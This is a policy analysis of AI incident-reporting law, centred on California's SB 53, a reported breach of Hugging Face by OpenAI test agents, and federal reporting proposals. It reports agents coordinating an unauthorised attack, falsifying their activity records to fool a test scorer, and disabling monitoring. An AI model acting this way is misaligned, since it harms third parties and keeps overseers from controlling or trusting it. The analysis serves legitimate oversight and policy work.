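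At a California State Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A Cal OES spokesperson also told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That is true, but neither remark addresses the harder question of whether this incident involved reportable deception.

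The legislators may not have known to ask, because the background paper for the hearing left out deception, the only category of reportable incident that could have applied. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

Sixteen days after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research published evidence on this point. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own activity, and about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined contained false entries. The agents were trying to deceive the automated system that scored the test, which they wrongly believed would check the transcripts for cheating. Greenblatt (2026)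 writes in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The false entries were small trials that a reader would easily notice.

These findings strengthen the case that OpenAI should have reported the incident. The statute's test is whether a model used deceptive techniques against its developer, and the intended audience need not be a human employee. The scoring system was OpenAI's, and a company that monitors its agents by reading their transcripts has a problem if the agents can falsify those transcripts. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test is different from evading supervision, and that, in the transcripts the investigators saw, the agents never managed to alter the master copy of their records.

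The third part remains doubtful. Hundreds of agents attacking a company together, without instructions, looks like evidence of a higher catastrophic risk. But under the statute, that evidence must come from how the model deceives its developer, and the deception was much less impressive than the hacking. So OpenAI still has a reasonable argument that it had no duty to report, though a weaker one than it had at the time of the hearing.

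SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. OpenAI knew by 21 July that its own models were responsible, so a report would have been due by 5 August at the latest. The investigators' findings about deception could have started a new 15-day period, and Cal OES could have reconsidered the question then. Mission Local's article covers those findings but does not indicate that Cal OES did so.

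A later disclosure fits the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The agents were apparently doing ordinary work rather than taking a test. The duty to report would still depend on whether they used deception and how much it raised the risk. The public wouldn't know if OpenAI filed a report, because the law keeps reports confidential.

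### Where the public's information came from

Arnold and Llerena also listed questions that officials would need answered to learn from the break-in. SB 53 wouldn't have required OpenAI to answer most of them, even if the incident had been reportable. By November, other sources had answered several of the questions.

| Question | What became known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was it to leave the test environment? | It had no direct internet access, and the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw | OpenAI |
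| What led the agents to cheat? | Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake | METR |
| How closely did the models resemble public ones? | A public model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and an internal one for most of the rest | Greenblatt |
| Were there earlier signs? | Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May | OpenAI's conference presentation |
| How did OpenAI find out? | Accounts conflict | OpenAI and California's lawsuit |
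| Were its safeguards adequate? | Unresolved | California's lawsuit |

OpenAI volunteered much more than an SB 53 report requires, including that it had turned off safeguards. But it disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and begun reconstructing what happened. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a developer would volunteer an incident no outsider had noticed.

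A company's own account may also be unreliable where its reputation is most at stake. OpenAI's first post credited its security team with discovering the "anomalous activity internally". The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both accounts could be true if the security team saw something odd and didn't recognise what it was. Reuters had reported on 24 July, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI didn't notice the attack for a week.

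METR and Redwood Research provided the best evidence on what the agents did and why. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI didn't pay them, though METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

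OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using the message boards since May. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions.

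METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. Anyone who investigates at a company's invitation will face the same pressure, which is a good reason to have some investigators who don't need the company's permission.

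Journalists found things that OpenAI hadn't announced. In September, according to Mission Local, Reuters tied the company to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. The incident happened two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it bears on whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

Officials in other states also relied on the press. On 3 August, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced that 15 states were demanding information from the company. Their letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), cites Reuters and a technology website for its account of the attack. Alabama, one of the 15, also issued a subpoena, which *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's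 Office, 2026) announced on 21 August. Alabama has no AI incident reporting law and evidently didn't need one to open an investigation.

### California's lawsuit and the undisclosed incidents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safety practices.

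This investigation produced the year's most useful number. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The public therefore did not know about at least two-thirds of them, four months after the Hugging Face attack had made such incidents front-page news.

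The figure comes from allegations that haven't gone to trial, and an agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have may count the same as one that attacked a company. The figure also can't show how often OpenAI loses control of its agents, because it doesn't come with the number of test runs. Eighty incidents would be one in every 125,000 runs if OpenAI did 10 million, but one in every 1,250 if it did 100,000.

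Even so, the gap between 80 and 27 is where a reporting duty could have added the most. Cal OES would have learned less from a report on the Hugging Face attack than from OpenAI's own post of 21 July. With a one-sentence report on each of the 50 or more undisclosed incidents, it would have known that they existed, which the attorney general could learn only by investigating.

Subpoenas didn't produce full answers either. The complaint says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. He also objected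 that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major developer had identified.

The suit seeks penalties under California's general law against unfair business practices rather than SB 53, and asks the court to treat OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance. The unfair-practices law allows $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models, which could matter more than the penalties.

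So California learned of the incidents through the investigative powers of an old law. SB 53 may still have helped indirectly by giving the attorney general's office a reason to learn about AI companies, but the complaint's opening account of the case doesn't rely on any incident reports.

### Anthropic, Meta and the developers that stayed silent

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The Assembly's background paper attributes them to a setup mistake that left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case that its first search had missed. Meta disclosed similar incidents, and according to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of them.

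In late July, KQED had listed Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI among the developers that had reported no such escapes, but warned that this didn't necessarily mean they had none. Meta's disclosure within weeks showed that its silence in July was not evidence of better safety.

These disclosures also show that charting incidents by disclosure date would be misleading. The chart would show a sudden rise in the summer, since the public learned about nearly all the known cases between July and November, but agents had been causing problems at OpenAI since at least May. Much of the rise came from companies reviewing old records, which SB 53 doesn't require them to do.

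The known cases are also a skewed sample. Most involved computers that did not belong to the developer, and deception that stays inside a developer's own network is much less likely to become public.

### What Cal OES has to publish

Cal OES isn't required to publish anything about the reports it receives until its first annual summary, due from January 2027. In August, even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, didn't seem to know whether it had received any. She told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when the law passed.

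Her committee may eventually learn more than the public does, because legislators can see incident reports, though CalMatters (2025) noted that the reports may be redacted.

If January's summary lists no incidents, there will be at least three possible explanations. Developers may have had no incident that met the definition, they may have had one but read the definition narrowly, or they may have broken the law. Readers won't be able to tell which from the summary. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, which rules out the more comforting explanation that very little went wrong.

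A summary that lists one or two incidents would be easier to interpret, because it would at least show that a developer had recognised a reportable event and filed a report. It would be more useful if Cal OES named the type of incident. A case of deception, for example, would show that some developer had read the law as covering deception, a reading Cal OES ignored in its public remarks.

### Proposals to broaden the law

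OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

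The monitoring requirement would fix a weakness in SB 53, which lets a developer avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. The definition is narrower than it first appears. Arnold and Llerena propose a broader trigger that would cover loss of control and stolen models even when nobody has been harmed, as well as events that expose a failure of safety or security. The table applies each version to four incidents at OpenAI, treating its proposed definition as a reporting trigger.

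| Incident | SB 53 now | OpenAI's definition | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
| Hijacking of a German website | No | Only if it put confidential information at risk | Yes |
| Break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Only if the deception test applies | No, because no third party was involved | Yes |
| Internal agents disabling monitoring | Only if the deception test applies | No | Yes |

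OpenAI's version would therefore cover the incident that had already embarrassed it but miss two others that arguably reveal more about whether it can control its models. Combining OpenAI's duty to monitor with Arnold and Llerena's trigger would work better.

The broader trigger would produce many more reports. If all of OpenAI's 80 or more incidents qualified, OpenAI alone would have filed more than one report a week over the year. The burden would be light if each initial report took a page. The added reports would also give California enough cases to sort by type and compare over time, which it can't do with one or two a year. Cal OES would need staff to read the reports, and figures on test runs to interpret the total.

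Critics have questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that large companies could absorb compliance costs that start-ups couldn't. This objection is stronger against expensive security requirements than against a short incident report. Kimura also accepted that a good rule can serve the interests of the company that proposes it.

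Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI made its request. But California's legislative session was almost over by then, and The Next Web doubted any amendment could pass in time. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

Some of SB 53's limits were deliberate compromises. In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual outside audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in the comparison, but SB 53's legislative record supports his general point. A California State Assembly (2025) analysis from September lists late changes that limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that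 actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Even with a broader trigger, reports would contain little detail unless the state also asked for more. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a template. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises what the code's signatories must give regulators after a serious incident, including the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within two to 15 days, updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. When an incident qualifies in both places, California could get an account of the causes by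 asking for a copy of the European report, which would take the company little extra work.

### What the published frameworks revealed

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, so anyone can compare a developer's promises with the safety documents it releases alongside each model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made this comparison twice in 2026 and accused OpenAI of breaking the law both times.

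The February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards to stop any model with that rating from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of a model's independence, so it had relied on indirect tests and expert judgement.

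OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report released with the model, but the dispute is hard to settle from the outside. It also exposes a weakness in the law. A developer writes the rules that bind it, so it benefits if they are vague. The law requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework, but doesn't clearly prevent it from calling a change a clarification.

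The September complaint is more straightforward. In May, OpenAI had published a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to rating each new model from one to three on four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the documents for any major model released since, including GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

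OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. It assessed the new models under that framework and gave Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity risk. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. Astra therefore has no rating for a risk that had materialised at Hugging Face two months before the model's release.

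OpenAI may have given its models these ratings internally without publishing them. That would answer the charge that it ignored its framework, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model. The complaint about publication therefore looks stronger, unless OpenAI can show that its published evaluations covered loss of control under another name.

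In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't comment on possible investigations. The November complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what the Midas Project alleged. If those policies include the published framework, the attorney general could seek SB 53's penalties even though the state never treated the Hugging Face attack as a reportable incident. The framework has a section on how OpenAI detects, investigates and reports critical safety incidents, so the attorney general could also check whether OpenAI followed that process in July.

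Before SB 53 took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The prediction was fairly accurate for 2026, but it missed the role of watchdogs. The Midas Project could find possible violations because the framework and the model documents were public. Nobody outside government can check incident reports in a similar way.

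Two complaints about one company reveal little about the others, but the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses nine leading AI companies about twice a year. KQED reports that the index's most recent edition at the time found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. The index wasn't designed to measure compliance with SB 53 and can't show that the law caused these changes, although requiring companies to keep their promises gives them an obvious reason to promise less.

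The frameworks will be hard to compare as long as each developer chooses which risks to rate and on what scale. A "high" rating in one framework and a two out of three in another may describe the same danger, and even OpenAI's two documents differ from each other. Ten months after the law took effect, Ziosi and colleagues were still asking California how detailed a framework must be.

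## What attempts at a single federal rule show

A federal law could fix several weaknesses in the state AI laws. One office would receive every report, so nobody would count an incident three times, and Congress could choose a broader trigger than California's. But Congress has considered a single national rule for data breaches since 2003 without passing one, and some of the bills would have collected less information than the states do.

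### Breach bills since 2003

Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced the first major bill in June 2003, days before her state's breach law took effect. It used much the same trigger as California's and died in committee. After the ChoicePoint letters of 2005, members of Congress introduced almost twenty more bills within two years (Regan 2009, *Federal Security Breach Notifications*). Committees approved six of them, but none became law.

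One reason was that eight committees, by Regan's count, had a claim on the subject. In 2006 two House committees each replaced the text of the other's bill with its own, and the House voted on neither version.

The table shows the main proposals. For the two Senate bills of 2005, the triggers come from Internet News' *Data Breaches And Congress*.

| Proposal | When companies would have to notify people | Effect on state breach laws | Where it stopped |
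|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of Risk to Personal Data Act, 2003 | when an intruder acquired unencrypted data | displaced inconsistent laws | Senate committee |
| Personal Data Privacy and Security Act, 2005 | unless the company found "no significant risk" | displaced them | full Senate never voted |
| Identity Theft Protection Act, 2005 | if there was a "reasonable risk" of identity theft | displaced them | full Senate never voted |
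| Data Accountability and Trust Act, 2009 | unless there was no reasonable risk of identity theft, fraud or other unlawful conduct | displaced them | passed the House, but the Senate never voted |
| White House proposal, 2011 | unless there was no reasonable risk of harm or fraud | displaced them | neither chamber voted |
| White House proposal, 2015 | unless there was no reasonable risk of harm or fraud | displaced them | House committee |
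| Data Security and Breach Notification Act, 2015 | unless there was no reasonable risk of identity theft, economic loss or fraud | displaced them, along with state data security laws | full House never voted |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | no breach rule | left them in place | full House never voted |
| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | no breach rule | left them in place | House committee cancelled its vote |

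The 2009 bill got furthest. It passed the House by voice vote that December, which suggests that few members objected strongly, but the Senate didn't vote on it or on its own bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved three bills in the next Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Federal Data Security Breach Legislation* (2012) describes all three as similar in structure, but that agreement evidently wasn't enough to pass a law.

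After Feinstein's first bill, every breach rule in the table included some test of harm. The two privacy bills would have displaced many state privacy laws but expressly preserved the state breach laws. By then all fifty states had a breach law, and the sponsors may have decided that replacing them wasn't worth the fight.

### The dispute over floor and ceiling

Companies wanted a federal law mainly because of the state laws. In May 2005 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked Congress for a national rule before the states could create what it called "an onerous regulatory environment". Banks soon made the same request a priority. A federal law that set only a minimum standard would have done little for either group, because companies would still have had to follow every stricter state law.

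Regan reports that companies also wanted to notify people only when a breach carried a significant chance of harm, and to make that judgement mostly themselves. They argued that people who received too many letters would ignore the important ones. That is a reasonable concern about warnings, but it doesn't justify leaving a breach out of an official record, since a company can report to a regulator without sending letters to the people affected.

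State officials had the opposite interest. In October 2005, 47 attorneys general asked Congress for a tough, far-reaching law that would not displace state laws. In July 2015, 47 attorneys general again opposed preemption, which could by then have displaced many more state laws. Regan counts twenty states with breach laws in early 2006, and by 2015 there were 47.

The two sides were therefore arguing about both whether federal law should be a ceiling and when companies should have to give notice. A ceiling with California's trigger would have given companies one rule with little loss of protection for consumers, but adding a harm test would have let companies skip notices that California required. Since most bills combined a ceiling with a harm test, a legislator who supported uniformity could still oppose them for weakening protection. In committee, Democrats objected that bills were too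 lax about when companies had to give notice and would override stronger state laws. Republicans doubted that more notices would help consumers enough to justify the cost.

The wording of a preemption clause also determines which state laws survive. The 2015 act would have barred states from enforcing any rule "relating to or with respect to the security of data in electronic form", or any rule on breach notices. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Security and Breach Notification Legislation*, published that December, notes that at least 12 states had data security laws. Massachusetts, for example, required companies to keep a written security programme and review it every year. The federal act would have replaced those laws with a general duty to take reasonable precautions.

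Congress did pass breach rules for particular fields. A 2006 law covered the Department of Veterans Affairs, after the department exposed information about 26.5 million veterans. The 2009 health-data law, passed as part of a large economic stimulus bill, created the federal register discussed earlier. It set a minimum standard and left stronger state rules in place. At the time, 44 states already had breach laws, which evidently didn't prevent Congress from adding a federal requirement.

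### Whether the federal bills would have produced better data

The bills differed most in which breaches companies would have had to report to the government. The 2009 bill required companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission whenever they had to notify consumers. The White House proposals generally required a report only if a breach affected more than 5,000 people or involved a very large database or some government data. The 2015 act set the threshold at 10,000 people.

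In the earlier example, a breach affected 600 people in each of five states. Under the 2009 bill, one federal office would have received a single report covering all 3,000 people. That is clearly better than the three state records, which concerned 1,800 people and had to give a count for only 1,200 of them. Under the 2015 act, no government office would have received a report, because the act overrode state filing requirements and required no federal filing for a breach of that size.

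For a large breach such as Conduent's, a federal filing might have replaced the conflicting state totals with one national figure, although the company could still have revised it several times. But most breaches are small, so a threshold of 10,000 people nationally would probably have removed most of the entries in a register such as Indiana's, which includes breaches of any size.

The White House proposals improved on most state laws by requiring any company that relied on the harm exemption to send its risk assessment to the Federal Trade Commission. Officials could then have checked how often companies used the exemption and whether their reasons were sound, which few states can do now.

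### Overlapping federal duties

Federal reporting rules can also form a patchwork. Congress created a council in 2022 to coordinate federal rules on reporting cyber incidents. The council's 2023 report counted 52 requirements in effect or proposed, according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). Twenty-two agencies ran the 45 already in effect. The council's chair, Robert Silvers of the Department of Homeland Security, called the situation "too much of a patchwork" in Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023).

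The department found that agencies used different definitions, thresholds, deadlines and forms, the same problems that researchers find in state breach laws. TechTarget reported that the department proposed a model definition that agencies could adapt to their sectors, and Federal News Network reported that it proposed a common form. The department also asked Congress to exempt incident reports from federal public-records law.

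Three years later, companies still complained of overlapping reporting requirements. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, held a panel with industry representatives. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account of the panel by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes how a credit union might have to report one incident to three agencies. Its own regulator allows 72 hours, the securities regulator allows four business days, and a proposed rule for critical infrastructure would allow between 24 and 72 hours.

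These duties also use different tests for what must be reported. The securities rule covers incidents that matter to investors, while the credit union regulator's rule covers those that affect whether an institution can keep serving its members. Adding up the reports would double-count some incidents and miss those that met neither test. The panel had only six industry representatives, chosen from organisations that had commented on the rules, so it shows what companies complain about but not how much the overlap costs them.

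A high reporting threshold can leave a national system with almost no incidents to count, as the electricity industry shows. According to Ampyx Cyber, the industry's mandatory standard for reporting cyber incidents produced 16 reports in its first four years, and none of them met the standard's definition of a reportable incident. Companies can file these reports on a form that the Department of Energy already uses for another duty, so sharing a form is possible, but it doesn't make up for a definition that excludes nearly everything companies see.

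### The 2022 law that still has no reports

In March 2022 Congress required companies in critical infrastructure, such as power and water, to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The requirement can't take effect until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes a rule that defines who must report and which incidents count. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finalize it. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026.

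*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the review was still pending on 10 November. More than four and a half years after Congress passed CIRCIA, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. By contrast, California's AI law took effect about three months after the governor signed it.

Much of the delay has come from disputes over scope. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* notes that the proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations. Many of them asked for a narrower rule, a lighter burden and closer alignment with other duties. CISA also had to postpone public meetings planned for spring 2026 because the department's funding lapsed. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal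 News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

An AI rule for a handful of large developers should be faster to write, because Congress could largely settle who must report in the law itself. Officials would still have to decide what counts as an incident, which has proved difficult for cyberattacks. If Congress left that decision to an agency, the first report could take years to arrive.

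While the rule was pending, CISA improved its voluntary form. Since November, the agency has asked what type of attack occurred and which techniques the attackers used, in terms from a widely used catalogue. Many breach notices omit this information. But companies can choose not to file the form, so the data may still be incomplete.

### Federal efforts to displace state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered blocking state AI regulation without replacing it with a federal rule. The House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI models, but the bill gave no government office the power to demand incident reports. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a revised version of the ban, which tied it to federal funding. The House version would have prevented California from enforcing SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed less than three months after the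 Senate vote.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the amendment that removed the ban. As a House member, she had introduced the 2015 breach act, which would have displaced 47 state laws, according to EDUCAUSE's *Data Breach Notification Legislation on the Agenda for 114th Congress*. In 2025 she wanted to protect, among other things, a Tennessee law against unauthorised AI copies of musicians' voices, and argued that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states'. The two positions are compatible, since the 2015 act contained a federal rule, but her vote shows how a state law can give a legislator who is otherwise open to preemption a reason to resist it.

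President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, he created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

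In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. CSIS describes them as a light-touch framework that would override existing and future state AI laws the administration considers cumbersome. If Congress passed such a law without a reporting duty, its effect on incident data would resemble that of the 2025 ban. With a reporting duty, the usefulness of the data would depend on which events had to be reported and what questions were on the form.

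The administration has preferred voluntary measures for the most advanced models. In June it set up a framework that lets companies give the government early access to models. On 29 September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House later told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

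The accord is voluntary, so it can't displace state law or require a company to report an incident. The auditors could help if companies let them search for unreported incidents, but a company that disliked an auditor's questions could withdraw without breaking any law.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

A House bill of 25 June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities in their models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that covers attempts to evade human oversight. Such a rule would include some near misses that SB 53 leaves out, since a developer could have to report an attempt even if it didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

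A month later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with other members. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original version combined incident reporting and independent audits with uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Industry had sought the same bargain on data breaches, with one federal duty replacing many state ones.

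By December the bargain had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | How the federal government could learn about incidents | Effect on state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
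|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, original | developers report them | uniform national standards | pending, with a revised version from Trahan |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | independent organisations evaluate models | stronger laws stay | not passed; Obernolte not formally a sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | independent organisations evaluate models, and release requires approval | stronger laws stay | not passed |
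| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators work inside companies | stronger laws stay | discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The second column covers only the main means of oversight, so a proposal may also require companies to report incidents. The revised FRONTIER Act presumably keeps the original's reporting duty. But the newer proposals rely less on a company's willingness to report on itself, which addresses the weakness seen in California. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed that agents were using unauthorised message boards in May, without waiting for anyone to decide whether the law required a report.

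The MONITOR Act would also give the government leverage that Cal OES lacks. A company that needs approval to release a model has good reason to answer the regulator's questions, just as insurance companies answer a regulator that can revoke their licences. But the company also has a reason to hide an embarrassing incident until it gets approval, so the regulator would need a way to check for unreported incidents.

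The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability should encourage them to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack. It could also make their lawyers more reluctant to let investigators write down what went wrong, as happened after data breaches. Legal protection for incident documents, which Schwarcz and colleagues propose, would fit well in the same bill.

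None of these proposals is likely to produce reports soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described little consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a strong bill. But bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could also veto whatever passes.

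Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after signing, though the Commerce Secretary could start issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Trump signed the act in March 2027, most of it would apply from September 2028. By then California should have published two annual summaries of incidents and New York one.

### Whether to wait for Congress

Supporters of state laws can cite this record as evidence that waiting for Congress means having no data. For breaches, they are mostly right. More than 23 years after Feinstein's first bill, federal law still imposes no general duty to report a breach, and outside fields such as health and finance, most of what the public knows about breaches comes from state laws.

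The history gives little support to the objection that the states may have caused the delay by making a federal law seem less urgent. Congress paid serious attention to breaches only after California's law had forced ChoicePoint to reveal one, and companies lobbied for a national rule because they faced several state ones. Without the state laws, there would have been less evidence of a problem and less demand for a federal solution.

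The same seems to be happening with AI. CSIS notes that the core elements of the state laws have inspired proposals for a federal bill. Congress can also learn from the mistakes in an early state law. Anyone drafting a federal reporting trigger now knows that Cal OES did not treat the Hugging Face attack as reportable under California's trigger.

The opposite lesson is that state laws create interests that later block a better national rule. ITIF's *The State of Privacy* argues that the longer Congress waits to pass a privacy law, the more entrenched the differences between states may become. It compares 21 broad state privacy laws and finds that they differ in important ways, although many drew on models from California or Virginia. Each new law also adds an attorney general who will want to keep the power it grants and a legislature that won't want Congress to lower its standard.

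State interests probably made it harder to replace the breach laws, particularly by 2022, when the privacy bills no longer included provisions to do so. But those interests can't fully explain why Congress never replaced the laws. In 2009, when about 45 states already had breach laws, the House passed a bill by voice vote that would have barred stricter state rules. Disputes between committees and arguments over the harm test also stopped bills, and neither depended on states defending their own rules.

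It is also unclear whether the states blocked a better rule. They helped resist the 2015 act, which would have ended the state registers and collected no federal report on most small breaches. The failure of the 2009 bill was a greater loss for anyone who wanted national data, but the bill passed the House easily before stalling in the Senate, so its failure is weak evidence of state obstruction.

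The record suggests that state laws make it harder to pass a federal ceiling, which would bar states from requiring more, but needn't prevent a federal floor, which would set only a minimum. For AI incidents, a floor could provide most of the benefits of uniformity through one federal form, one incident number, and one office that receives every report. States could still ask extra questions, and developers would have to answer only a few state offices.

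State AI laws may also be less of an obstacle to a federal rule than the breach laws were, because all three already allow recognised federal reporting to replace state reports. Illinois sets stricter conditions for this than the other two.
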